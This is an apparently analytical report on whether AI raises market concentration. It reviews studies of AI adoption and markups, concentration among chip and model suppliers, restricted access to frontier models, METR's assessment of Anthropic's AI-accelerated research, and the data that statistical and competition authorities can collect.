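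Autor and colleagues explain this by a shift of sales towards the most productive "superstar" firms. Easier price comparison could cause such a shift, as could technology with a large fixed cost, which only a big firm can spread over enough sales. In their model, a firm's labour share (the part of its value added that it pays to workers) equals a constant divided by its markup, so firms with higher markups pay out a smaller share. Suppose one group of firms pays out 60% and the superstars 50%. If the superstars grow from 30% to 50% of the industry's value added, the industry's labour share falls from 57% to 55%, even though no individual firm's labour share has changed. Autor and colleagues found that most of the actual fall in the US labour share came from this kind of shift between firms.

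The rival explanation is that weak antitrust enforcement let large firms shut out competitors. Autor and colleagues doubt that this is the main cause, because the industries that became more concentrated also had faster growth in productivity and innovation, and trends were similar in Europe, where authorities have been tougher on large firms. They accept that weak enforcement may matter in some industries, and they call their test partial. A leader that won its position through efficiency could also raise barriers to entry later, and a thirty-year correlation would not rule that out.

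Information technology probably explains part of the rise in concentration. *Industry Concentration and Information Technology* (Bessen, 2020) attributes most of the rise to proprietary IT, on which US firms spend some $250 billion a year, and finds that the top four firms in each industry benefit disproportionately. *Information Technology, Firm Size, and Industrial Concentration* (Brynjolfsson, Jin and Wang, 2023) also concludes that IT investment was one of the main causes. Bessen's result is more relevant to capability concentration because it concerns software that firms keep for themselves. If it is right, AI that every firm can buy should affect market shares less than AI that firms build on their own data.

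Some economists dispute that concentration is a problem. In *No, Monopoly Has Not Grown*, a report from the technology-policy think tank ITIF, Atkinson and Lage de Sousa (2021) count only 4% of US industries as highly concentrated and find that the share with low concentration grew by about a quarter from 2002 to 2017. This conflicts less than it seems to with the findings of Autor and colleagues, because an economy can have few highly concentrated industries and still be more concentrated than it was in 1982. Autor and colleagues also start twenty years earlier, and they average concentration across industries, giving more weight to those with larger sales, while Atkinson and Lage de Sousa count industries.

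### AI hiring and concentration from 2010 to 2025

The first broad evidence on AI itself comes from Babina, Fedyk and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence, firm growth, and product innovation*. They measured each firm's AI investment by the share of its employees with AI skills. They identified those skills by finding which ones appear alongside machine learning, computer vision and language processing in 180 million job advertisements, then searched for the most closely related ones in 535 million people's job histories.

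One study compared changes in AI staff with changes in firm size among about 1,000 listed US firms outside the technology sector from 2010 to 2018. Firms whose share of AI staff grew by one standard deviation more had 19.5% more sales growth and 18.1% more employment growth. Sales responded after two to three years, and firms that invested in AI had not been growing faster beforehand. The study also used an instrument based on whether a firm had traditionally recruited from universities that were strong in AI research before businesses took an interest in it. This gave larger effects, with wide margins of error.

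Sales and employment grew together, so sales per worker did not rise, and neither did revenue-based TFP. A regulator looking only at productivity would have missed the firms' growth. The firms also registered more trademarks and product patents, and Babina and colleagues conclude that AI helped them grow by developing products.

Growth was stronger among firms that were already large, and industries that invested more in AI became more concentrated. With controls, one standard deviation more AI investment was associated with an HHI about 120 points higher and a market share 1.4 percentage points higher for the largest firm. Both estimates are marginally significant. The industry comparison also lacks the safeguards of the firm-level comparison, so other features of these industries may explain why they became more concentrated.

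*Will AI Intensify or Weaken Market Competition?* (Firooz, Leduc and Liu, 2026), a San Francisco Fed working paper marked as an incomplete draft, extends the comparison to 2025. It measures AI use by the share of job advertisements in which employers ask for AI skills. This share grew nationally from about 0.5% in 2010 to over 2.5% in 2025. The table shows the outcomes associated with a one-standard-deviation larger increase in the share.

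| Change in the industry | 2010–2018 | 2019–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Sales share of the largest firm | +8.1 points | +0.1 points |
| HHI | +30% | +0.6% |
| Average markup | +5% | +4% |

The link with concentration disappeared in the second period, but the link with markups remained. Firooz and colleagues present the first column as a replication of Babina and colleagues. The two estimates have the same direction, but 8.1 points is almost six times the earlier 1.4. This may be partly because Firooz and colleagues kept only the 88 industries with at least five listed firms, compared with 275 industries in the earlier study.

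The 0.1 in the second column has a standard error of 1.3 points, so the true figure could plausibly lie anywhere between about −2.5 and +2.7. That range excludes another 8 points but not the 1.4 that Babina and colleagues found. The link has probably weakened, but a modest one could remain.

Job advertisements also miss firms that subscribe to AI, so by 2025 an industry full of subscribers would look like one without AI. Such random errors push an estimate towards zero. But they should have weakened the link with markups too, and that link barely changed.

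But the markup here is sales divided by the cost of goods sold, which rises when a firm moves spending from support staff to software. Babina and colleagues found no change in markups at firms that invested in AI, but they left out technology firms, which Firooz and colleagues seem to include. *Competition in the age of AI* (2026), an OECD paper by Sara Calligaris and colleagues, finds no significant increase in market power among firms that adopted older, non-generative AI, but faster markup growth among firms that patent AI, particularly in information and communication technology. Together, these results suggest that higher markups go with developing AI more than with using it.

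### A model in which concentration rises and then falls

Firooz and colleagues explain the fading link with a model in which firms differ in efficiency. A firm can pay a fixed cost to use AI, which then does part of the work of its ordinary staff. This is worthwhile only for firms above a certain efficiency, which are also the largest. Larger firms charge higher markups because their customers are less sensitive to price. With the values the researchers chose, a firm with average output charges 16% above marginal cost, and one with ten times that output charges 32%.

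When AI becomes cheaper, firms that already use it cut their costs and gain market share, which raises concentration. But some smaller firms then find the fixed cost of using AI worth paying, and they win customers back. In the model, the first effect is larger until about 15% of firms use AI, so concentration peaks there and then falls. It also peaks near 15% if the fixed cost falls while the price of AI does not, because the first new users are still among the largest tenth of firms and the later ones are not.

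Cheaper AI lowers the marginal cost of every firm that uses it, so the average markup keeps rising even after concentration has started to fall. A lower fixed cost of adoption eventually brings in small firms with low markups, and the average falls. Because the measured link between AI use and markups stayed positive, Firooz and colleagues infer that AI has spread more because it became cheaper than because adopting it became easier.

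With about 18% of US firms using AI, Firooz and colleagues predict that further adoption will reduce concentration. The margin is narrow, because their model produces an adoption rate of 15.2% instead of the 18% it was meant to match, which is almost exactly the rate at which concentration peaks. The 18% also depends on how the Census Bureau words its question, and the older wording gave 10%, well short of the peak. The timing is also awkward, because US adoption by the Census measure was below 15% for most of 2019 to 2025, when the model implies that AI should still have been raising concentration. They could answer that the industries with the most AI passed the peak earlier than the rest, but they do not test this.

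A bigger problem is that the basic model assumes every firm that adopts AI uses the same amount per worker, because all users face the same prices and combine AI with labour in the same way. A small firm that adopts AI therefore cuts its costs by the same percentage as the largest one. In OpenAI's telemetry, however, the heaviest users generate several times as many tokens per active user as typical ones. In another version of the model, firms improve their AI with their own data, which favours large firms, and concentration still rises and then falls. But that version does not allow for small firms that pay for AI and barely use it.

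To see how much this matters, suppose 10 large firms have half of an industry's sales and 90 small ones share the other half. Each firm passes its efficiency gain on in lower prices, and e is 4 as before.

| Who uses AI | Adoption rate | Gain at large firms | Gain at small users | Sales share of the 10 large firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0% | | | 50.0% |
| Large firms only | 10% | 5% | | 53.7% |
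| Half the small firms join, with equal gains | 55% | 5% | 5% | 51.8% |
| Half the small firms join but use AI lightly | 55% | 5% | 1% | 53.3% |
| As above, and large firms use AI more | 55% | 10% | 1% | 56.7% |

The third row shows the outcome Firooz and colleagues predict. In the last row, adoption is as widespread as in the third, but concentration is higher than when only the large firms used AI. Rising adoption can therefore be expected to lower concentration only if small firms also gain about as much from AI as large ones do.

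### Do gains for weaker workers reach weaker firms?

The best reason to expect small or lagging firms to gain more from AI is that it often helps weaker workers most. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,174 adults in Argentina solved a business problem, some of them with an AI assistant assigned at random. Without AI, better-educated participants scored 0.55 standard deviations higher than the others. With AI, the gap was 0.14, about three quarters smaller. When everyone then answered follow-up questions without AI, the gap among those who had used it was 0.20.

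Cruces and colleagues summarise a trial of 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group in which AI improved the weaker consultants' work by about 43% and the stronger consultants' work by 17%.

Not every study agrees. Cruces and colleagues also cite data on more than 160,000 software developers in which the gains went mainly to experienced ones. In the trial that comes closest to comparing firms, entrepreneurs in Kenya received business advice from AI. The advice did not change their revenue or profit on average, but those who had been doing well gained and those who had been doing badly lost. Unlike employees, whose managers assign their tasks and can catch mistakes, entrepreneurs have to judge the advice alone.

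Even where AI narrows the gap between strong and weak workers, its effect on firms depends on who uses it. Suppose strong workers produce 100 units a day and weak ones 60, and AI raises their output to 105 and 85. One firm has 80% strong workers and the other has 20%.

| | Stronger firm | Weaker firm | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither uses AI | 92 | 68 | 35% |
| Both use AI | 101 | 89 | 13% |
| Only the stronger firm uses AI | 101 | 68 | 49% |

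The same levelling tool narrows the gap between the firms if both use it and widens it if only the stronger one does. The gap stays at 35% if the weaker firm gets about a third of its potential gain. The tool could therefore narrow the gap even if use is fairly unequal, but the gap would widen if the weaker firm had only a few rarely used licences.

Differences in workers' skill also explain only part of the productivity gap between firms. Among the US plants that Bloom and colleagues studied, the share of staff with a degree accounted for 4% to 16% of the gap between the top and bottom tenths. If AI removed three quarters of that part, the gap would shrink by 3% to 12%. AI has tended to go to firms that were already ahead. Calvino, Costa and Haerle (2026), in *Digital technology diffusion in the age of AI*, find that firms that adopt AI are more productive than others, partly because they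 already had more skilled staff and better technology.

### When revenue per employee records captured value

Comparisons between firms often use revenue per employee, because listed companies publish their revenue and headcount. Moggi (2026), in *The AI Regime*, argues that this ratio measures how much value a firm captures, which may not reflect extra output. He attributes the very high ratios at leading AI companies to pricing power, proprietary knowledge and the ability to charge for access to infrastructure.

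Revenue per employee can mislead at ordinary firms too. A firm with 100 employees and $30 million in sales has revenue of $300,000 per employee. If it replaces 20 of them, who cost $2 million a year, with an AI service that also costs $2 million, revenue per employee rises 25% to $375,000, even though output and total costs haven't changed. Value added per worker would rise by less, because value added excludes the supplier's fee.

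A software company that raises its prices by 25% because its customers cannot easily leave would show the same increase in revenue per employee. Moggi's argument is mostly conceptual, and pricing power probably doesn't explain everything, since customers would not pay much for a product that did nothing for them. But the argument means that a rise in revenue per employee needs to be read alongside a second figure, such as the number of customers served or total costs.

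### The same five firms in ten sectors

Concentration measures describe one industry at a time, which is a serious limitation for a technology that firms can use in almost any industry. Suppose there are ten sectors of equal size, each with five equal firms. Every sector has an HHI of 2,000, whether the sectors contain fifty different companies or the same five companies operate in all ten. Only pooling sales across the ten sectors distinguishes the two cases.

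| | HHI in each sector | HHI of the ten sectors pooled |
|---|---|---|
| Fifty separate companies | 2,000 | 200 |
| The same five companies in every sector | 2,000 | 2,000 |

Official data usually hide the overlap when one company operates in several industries. When Autor and colleagues calculate concentration, a company with sites in three industries counts as three firms. Databases of listed companies instead typically assign all of a company's sales to its main industry. The US Economic Census records which company owns each site, so the Census Bureau could measure the overlap without a new survey. In 1982, the largest firm in an industry also operated in 13 other industries on average. Leading firms have since focused more on their main business, so a return to operating in many industries would stand out.

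The pooled HHI does not measure market power, because an insurer and a cement maker do not compete, and customers in each sector have five suppliers in either case. The pooled HHI also shrinks quickly as more of the economy is included. If the ten sectors made up a tenth of the economy, the five companies would each have 2% of total sales and together add only 20 points to an economy-wide HHI. A more useful measure would be the number of sectors in which each company is among the top five. In the example, that number is one for each of the fifty companies and ten for each of the five.

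A company can spread across sectors for reasons unrelated to AI, such as cheap finance or acquisitions. A high sector count is therefore a reason to ask whether the company uses the same AI in each sector and whether rivals could get it.

Even the pooled figure misses a third possibility, that all fifty companies could be independent of one another but depend on a single AI supplier. The HHI of their sales would still be 2,000 in each sector and 200 overall, while the HHI of the AI they buy would be 10,000.

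### Concentration among AI suppliers

Competition between developers of AI models has been intense so far. According to Korinek and Vipra's *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024), OpenAI's GPT-4 had a clear technical lead in September 2023, but by September 2024, 14 companies had produced models that surpassed the original GPT-4. Most spending on generative AI initially went to products that used OpenAI's models. OpenAI's own products and Microsoft's together accounted for 69% of spending at the end of 2023.

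According to OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets*, the number of developers of language models rose from 9 in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026. The number offering the best performance available at some price rose from 2 to 8 over three years, and developers typically hold such a position for only a few months. The report also finds that quality-adjusted prices fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026. AI has not become 80% cheaper to use, however, because agents need far more tokens. If an agent uses ten times as many tokens for a task, the task costs about twice as much as before.

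The markets that supply these developers are much more concentrated. In 2023, Nvidia had about 90% of the market for graphics processors, the chips that run most AI, so that market's HHI was at least 8,100. Three companies had 74% of the cloud computing market, which gives an HHI of at least 1,825. Both figures are three years old. The OECD also points out that the leading technology companies work at several stages of the AI supply chain, so a company that rents out computing power may compete with its own customers in models and applications. It expects these risks to grow, but says more analysis is needed to determine whether concentration harms competition.

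The same firms can keep control of chips and data centres even if the leading AI models are quickly replaced. A developer may lose its technical lead within months, while the company that rents computing power to it earns money from whichever developer is ahead.

Suppliers' prices also affect competition among the firms that use AI. *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare* (Athey and Scott Morton, 2025) analyses a monopoly supplier that charges one fee for access and another for use. The usage fee raises the costs of the firms that buy AI, and the access fee keeps some firms out of the market. If a regulator caps one fee, the supplier recovers the money through the other. An access fee acts like the fixed cost in the model by Firooz and colleagues, so a powerful supplier could keep out the small firms whose entry is supposed to reduce concentration.

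A supplier can also refuse to sell. The OECD warns that selective access to the most capable models could favour large incumbents in fields such as cloud computing, cybersecurity and finance. A price index would not show this, because it covers only the models that customers can buy. Market shares would show it only after the favoured firms had taken sales from the rest.

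## AI capability that is not sold to everyone

A company can keep AI out of rivals' hands by refusing to sell it to them. Staff at the leading developers also do research with stronger models than the ones those developers sell.

### Unequal use and unequal access

An investigator can tell unequal use from unequal access by asking whether the lagging firm could buy access to the leader's model next week at the published price. OpenAI's lagging business customers could, since they have the same models as the leaders but use them much less. A firm that cannot get the model at any price has to wait, build its own or find a substitute. Capability concentration requires unequal access, either to the model or, as at KPMG, to the data connected to it.

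AI capability is most often unavailable to buyers because a developer uses a model before releasing it. Some delay is unavoidable, because staff have to test a model before customers get it. But a developer can also hold a model back for months because it is expensive to run, dangerous to release or worth more as a research tool than as a product.

Developers also release models in stages. In April 2026 Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at finding security flaws in software, only to selected organisations, so that they could repair their systems before attackers had similar tools. This gave any selected security company a tool that its excluded competitors could not buy, although restricting access may well have been the right decision.

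Governments can restrict access too. A US executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework in which developers give the government their top models up to 30 days before release. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), published on the legal site Lawfare, describes the result as a licensing system in practice.

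During the 19-day withdrawal in June, a firm that had built its work around Anthropic's best models was worse off than a competitor that used another supplier. With GPT-5.6, the customers admitted first gained an advantage over those still waiting. A 30-day government review could also give the developer a month's head start on its customers with a finished model, if its staff may use it during the review. Outsiders will struggle to establish who had which model and when. In early November the administration was refusing to release information on the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

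Cost and computing capacity can exclude firms even from a model on general sale. A developer with enough chips can set a thousand copies of a model to work on one problem and keep the best answer, while a small customer may be able to afford only one copy. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who estimates that AI companies use something like 10,000 times as much computing as ordinary users. That figure is loose, and part of any such difference exists because a company is larger than a person.

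### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence on what a developer gains from its own AI is METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at the company for eleven weeks. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks (standard tests of AI ability), computing power used for training, headcount and AI use. They did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or its unreleased models (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

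The main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results on many benchmarks into one score. METR estimates that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

Other analyses of the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports that, according to METR, the figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later acceleration, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

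METR concluded, partly from evidence it could not publish, that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Tasks with clear answers are the easiest to score, and METR is uncertain how far the gains extend to broader real-world work.

According to Mowshowitz, the estimate was about 1.7 until the calculation included Anthropic's most recent internal models. Someone with scores only for public models could have argued that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace.

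METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models is not the cause. If the 80% estimate is right, other improvements raised the pace from 1 to about 1.2 and AI raised it from there to 1.9, which would make Anthropic's progress about 60% faster than it would be without AI.

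METR compared Anthropic with its own past and not with its rivals, so that 60% does not measure Anthropic's AI-driven advantage. If OpenAI and Google gain as much from their own internal models, Anthropic has no such advantage over them, though all three would have one over developers that rely on public models. To find out, METR would need similar access to the other companies.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including intermediate measures of progress, estimates of how fast algorithms are improving, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI are also missing, so readers have to take the 80% figure largely on trust. Even METR, which saw the evidence, acknowledges that much of it had more than one plausible reading.

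Anthropic said it made the redactions because the information could speed up other developers. If that is accurate, Anthropic knows how to do things that at least some of its rivals do not. That would be a form of capability concentration for which the public evidence is a list of redactions.

Partway through the project, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between making models more capable and making them safe. METR took no payment apart from free tokens, which it used mostly for data analysis, but it notes that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

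### Anthropic's figures about itself

Most other public numbers on AI's role in Anthropic's research come from the company itself. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much research AI does, how well people oversee AI agents and how the company allocates computing power. Anthropic estimates that Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February.

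The Chinese news report *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (IT之家, 2026) describes how Anthropic estimated that Claude leads 26% of its internal AI research and development work. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and grouped them into 542 categories. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated AI's part in it on a scale devised by the research group Epoch AI, from 0 (no AI) to 5 (AI working entirely alone). Claude "leads" at level 4, where it does most of the task from general instructions while people supervise. None of the work reached level 5, but more than 90% of it involved at least collaboration between AI and staff.

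Some of the jump from 1% to 26% may come from where the threshold for level 4 is set. If many tasks were just below it in February, a modest improvement in the model would have pushed them all over. A separate Claude model may also share the first one's blind spots about Claude's work. The 26% also doesn't measure speed, because a team could hand a quarter of its work to an agent without finishing any sooner.

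According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's engineers were shipping 8 times as much code per quarter by June 2026 as they did from 2021 to 2025. In the securities filing for its planned share sale, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote over 90% of its code contributions in September. Daily code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level, as Infobae reported in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). US law penalises false statements in such filings, but a company selling shares also gains from appearing to be ahead.

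More code does not mean proportionally more research. METR (2026) published one researcher's way of converting between them in July. If coding took up half of researchers' time before AI, and AI multiplies their code by M, their research output rises by a factor of

M^0.5

For M = 8 this is 2.8, and more flexible versions of the model give 2.3 to 2.9. For M = 45 the same formula gives 6.7, although the two code figures are measured from different starting points. The calculation also assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025, which is doubtful if agents write longer programs than people would for the same job.

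Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, instead works backwards from the doubled pace. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Models improve through more training compute and better algorithms. In a simple version of the argument, Cotra assumes that each contributed half of the old pace and that compute keeps growing at the same rate. Algorithms must then improve three times as fast for the total pace to double, because 0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.

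Better algorithms require both researchers' work and experiments, which need computing power. If the two matter equally, progress rises with the square root of researchers' work, so a threefold acceleration requires nine times as much work. Cotra allows for a smaller acceleration and gets a range of 4 to 9 times as much work. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the estimate to about 10 times. Anthropic staff have informally put their own speed-up at about 12 times.

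The match between 10 and 12 is weaker support than it looks. Cotra's figure depends heavily on how much experiments matter. If progress rose with researchers' work to the power of 0.7 instead of 0.5, tripling progress would take only 4.8 times the work. Self-reports are also unreliable. In May, METR (2026) judged that a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report provided little evidence about the level of risk, citing the sample size, the framing and the difficulty of answering such questions accurately. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* raises similar doubts about a later survey, including what was asked and how long people spent answering.

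| Figure | Whose estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Claude led 26% of research work, August 2026 | Anthropic | Ratings by Claude |
| Claude wrote over 90% of code, September 2026 | Anthropic | Securities filing |
| Over 45 times as much code per engineer as in 2024 | Anthropic | Securities filing |
| Staff about 12 times faster | Anthropic staff | Informal self-reports |
| Model progress 1.9 times as fast | METR | Anthropic's benchmark scores |
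| AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration | METR | Judgement, on redacted evidence |
| Researchers about 10 times faster | Cotra | Calculation from METR's result |

Anthropic's safety policy also sets a threshold for when AI has dramatically accelerated progress. The threshold is met when Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR also read a private version, in which Anthropic was more hesitant. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below 2. It thought this was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above 2. From one indicator in that version, METR calculated an acceleration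 of 1.97.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. In early November, Anthropic stated in its securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and in an amended filing on 10 November it stated that it had met it. Anthropic based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

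The public statement changed from "not yet" to "met" within three months, although METR's range for the true figure was 1.3 to 3 and the private estimate had been close to 2 all along. A yes-or-no threshold is a poor source of data for tracking a developer's lead. Readers would have learned much more in August from the private estimate, published with its uncertainty.

### How quickly others catch up

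A developer's lead shrinks as others get AI that is as good. Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a capability that is ten times too expensive for a firm becomes affordable in about 11 months, and one that is a hundred times too expensive in under two years. Some prices have fallen much faster. The cost of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test fell 750-fold in less than 18 months, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents.

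Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail the best public models by some months. A firm that cannot buy from a particular developer, or does not want to depend on one, can therefore usually get a model comparable to the one that developer was selling not long before.

This limits how long a firm can keep an advantage from one model, but it does not close the gap with a developer that keeps improving. Epoch AI's figure is for a fixed level of ability, so a firm that can now afford what the leader used a year ago still lacks what the leader uses today. Comparisons of public models also leave out internal ones. If open models are six months behind a developer's public model, and its internal model is three months ahead of its public one, the open models are nine months behind the internal model.

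Acceleration also widens the gap in ability that a given delay creates. If the leaders are progressing twice as fast as before, a six-month delay now leaves others as far behind as a twelve-month delay did earlier.

### What a period of exclusive access is worth

Suppose two firms each produce $100 million of output a month, and one gets a model that raises its output by a share g. The other gets an equally good model T months later, when the developer releases it or when another developer catches up, whichever happens first. The leader's extra output over the whole period is

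g × T × $100 million

If g is 10% and T is three months, the leader gains $30 million, or 2.5% of a year's output. If T is twelve months, it gains $120 million. A firm that keeps its model secret for two years gains nothing from secrecy in the second year if rivals catch up after the first.

A firm's lead may also appear after its exclusive access has ended. Suppose that two firms each need six months to reorganise before they gain anything from a new model. The leader gets the model in January and its rival gets it in May, so the leader's output rises in July and the rival's in November. The leader is ahead from July to October, even though both firms have the same model by then. An economist who compared them in September would see that the leader was doing better with the same model, and would probably attribute the difference to management.

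Short periods of exclusive access can also add up to a continuous lead. If a developer starts using a new internal model every four months and releases each one three months later, it has a better model than its customers for nine months of the year. If it waits four months to release each one, it is always ahead, even though it never keeps a model to itself for longer than that.

Research is more complicated because progress accumulates. Suppose AI doubles a developer's pace of research, while a rival continues at the old pace until it gets equally good AI after T months. The table compares this case with the ordinary firm above.

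| Months until rivals catch up (T) | Ordinary firm's total gain, as a share of a year's output | Research lead at that point, in months of old-pace progress | The same lead at the new pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5% | 3 | 1.5 months |
| 6 | 5% | 6 | 3 months |
| 12 | 10% | 12 | 6 months |

An ordinary firm loses its lead when its rival gets the model. A developer keeps its research lead, because both developers then move at the same faster pace. With METR's figures, the research lead would grow somewhat more slowly, by about 0.7 months per month, even against a rival with no AI.

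The calculation assumes that the rival has to make every discovery itself. In practice it can read published papers, hire the leader's staff and study the leader's products, all of which would shrink the lead. But the leader could also use its lead to build a better research tool, which would widen the lead. Which effect is stronger probably depends on how much the leader publishes, and the redactions suggest that Anthropic sees some value in publishing less.

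### Why output statistics barely register the lead

When a developer uses AI for research, the research mainly produces knowledge about how to build the next model, which has no price until a product contains it. National accounts value in-house research at cost. If a developer spends $1 billion on research in each of two years and AI doubles its progress in the second, the accounts record $1 billion of research in both years and no change in output per researcher.

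The developer's measured productivity may even fall at first, which is the dip of the productivity J-curve. If it moves a fifth of its computing capacity from serving paying customers to running agents for its own researchers, it gives up sales now for a better model later.

The gain appears in the statistics when the developer sells a product built on the new model, perhaps a year after the research that made it possible. Sales and revenue per employee then jump. By then competitors may have a similar product and prices may be falling, so some of the gain will go to customers.

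### Earlier traces

Internal AI uses computing power long before it brings in revenue, so computing records are a natural place to look for it. Anthropic has published how it divided its computing power during the week of 13 to 20 July, but a single week can easily be untypical because a large training run may start or finish during it. Total training compute would also have been a poor guide in this case, since METR is confident that faster growth in it did not cause the acceleration in progress. Progress that speeds up while training compute grows as before is a better sign that something else, possibly AI, is contributing more.

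The activity of a developer's own agents may be more revealing. IT之家 reports that Anthropic analysed more than a billion decisions its agents made in August to find out how often its safety system blocked them. A developer that can count these decisions for safety purposes could also report the total every month, which would provide data on internal use that no outside supplier can.

Research output is another early sign of restricted capability, though the amount of code is easy to inflate and benchmark scores for public models arrive late. Anthropic's experience suggests that scores for internal models are worth asking for. Without the most recent internal scores, its progress looked about 1.7 times as fast as before, instead of 1.9 times.

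Hiring data helps only when an investigator can compare it with research output. Cotra doubts that hiring any number of people could have sped up Anthropic's research as much as AI has, because ten people do not get ten times as much done as one. If a developer's models improve much faster than its research staff grows, AI is a plausible reason. Headcount alone could mislead. A developer may stop hiring because AI has replaced junior researchers or because money is short, and it may hire more because AI makes each researcher more valuable.

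The most direct evidence of unsold capability is the release gap, the time between a developer's first internal use of a model and its sale to customers. Outsiders usually learn the first date only if the developer publishes it, which is one argument for compulsory disclosure. A long gap may be due to safety testing, a government review or a shortage of chips. Those explanations would be much less convincing if the gap grew only for the models that are best at research.

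## Combining the measures into a monitoring system

Authorities can already compel firms to hand over much of the evidence on AI-driven advantage, but none in the US, the UK or the EU seems to have combined it. The main obstacle is that the law bars statistical agencies, which know the sales, staff and ownership of nearly every firm, from sharing data on individual firms with regulators. Regulators can demand contracts and prices, but they need to know which firms to ask.

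### What authorities can already collect

| Information | US | UK | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business surveys | Title 13 of the US Code; annual surveys compulsory, two-weekly AI questions voluntary | Statistics of Trade Act 1947; main surveys compulsory, management survey voluntary | Regulation 2019/2152; member states survey firms' use of technology, including AI |
| Compulsory questions to firms | Federal Trade Commission Act, section 6(b) | Enterprise Act 2002; Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 | Regulation 1/2003; Digital Markets Act |
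| Reports by listed companies | Annual 10-K report, with AI only where it matters to investors | Annual report and price-sensitive news | Annual report and price-sensitive news |
| Internal use of the most advanced models | California law in force; New York law from January 2027 | No specific law | AI Act, mainly for models on the market |

American firms must answer the Annual Business Survey, according to the Census Bureau's *Frequently Asked Questions About the Annual Business Survey (ABS)*. But compulsory surveys are slow. In September 2025, the Census Bureau (2025) was still reporting on firms' use of AI and robots in 2022.

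The voluntary Business Trends and Outlook Survey is much faster. Answers collected up to 18 October 2026 came out on 22 October (Willison 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). But the bureau has changed its main AI question twice in a year. Because of an executive order, it has asked since 19 October about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this used to be called AI. It also draws a new sample every year and then leaves those businesses out for at least a year (Census Bureau, *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology*), so the survey can't track a firm from well before it adopted AI to well after.

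The U.S. Code (2022) restricts confidential statistical data to statistical purposes, so the data cannot be used for regulation or law enforcement that affects an identifiable firm. Within that limit, the Code allows the Census Bureau, BEA and BLS to share business data with one another. The Census Bureau announced in October 2026 that it would give BEA company-level answers from its voluntary surveys, according to The Census Project's *FRN on Census Bureau Data Sharing with BEA* (2026).

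The Census Bureau promises to keep firms' survey answers confidential, so an antitrust lawyer can't find out from it which firm has pulled ahead. The UK and the EU have similar limits. Firms answer these surveys partly because of that promise, and breaking it to identify a few leaders would probably ruin the data needed to find them.

Regulators can use published figures about groups of firms, but a Commerce Department order of June 2026 has made those harder to produce. According to *Explaining Department Administrative Order “Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products”* (2026) by APDU, an association of public data users, the Census Bureau and BEA may now protect confidentiality only by coarsening or withholding figures. APDU opposes the order and acknowledges that much of its effect is still unknown. Agencies usually withhold a figure when a few firms account for most of it, so figures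 for the industries of most interest here are the most likely to be withheld.

The order applies to core releases and experimental products, so it presumably covers the dispersion statistics, which are experimental. The Census Project's *How Will Methodology Restrictions Affect Demographic and Economic Data?* (2026) gives working papers as an example of what the order leaves out, so approved researchers who use the underlying records in secure data centres may still be able to publish more detail in a working paper.

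Competition authorities have stronger powers over fewer firms. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can order companies to answer detailed questions without accusing them of anything. In January 2024 it used this power to ask Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI about their AI partnerships, and its staff published a report a year later. Asking ten or more firms the same questions requires approval under the Paperwork Reduction Act, so the FTC tends to question nine or fewer.

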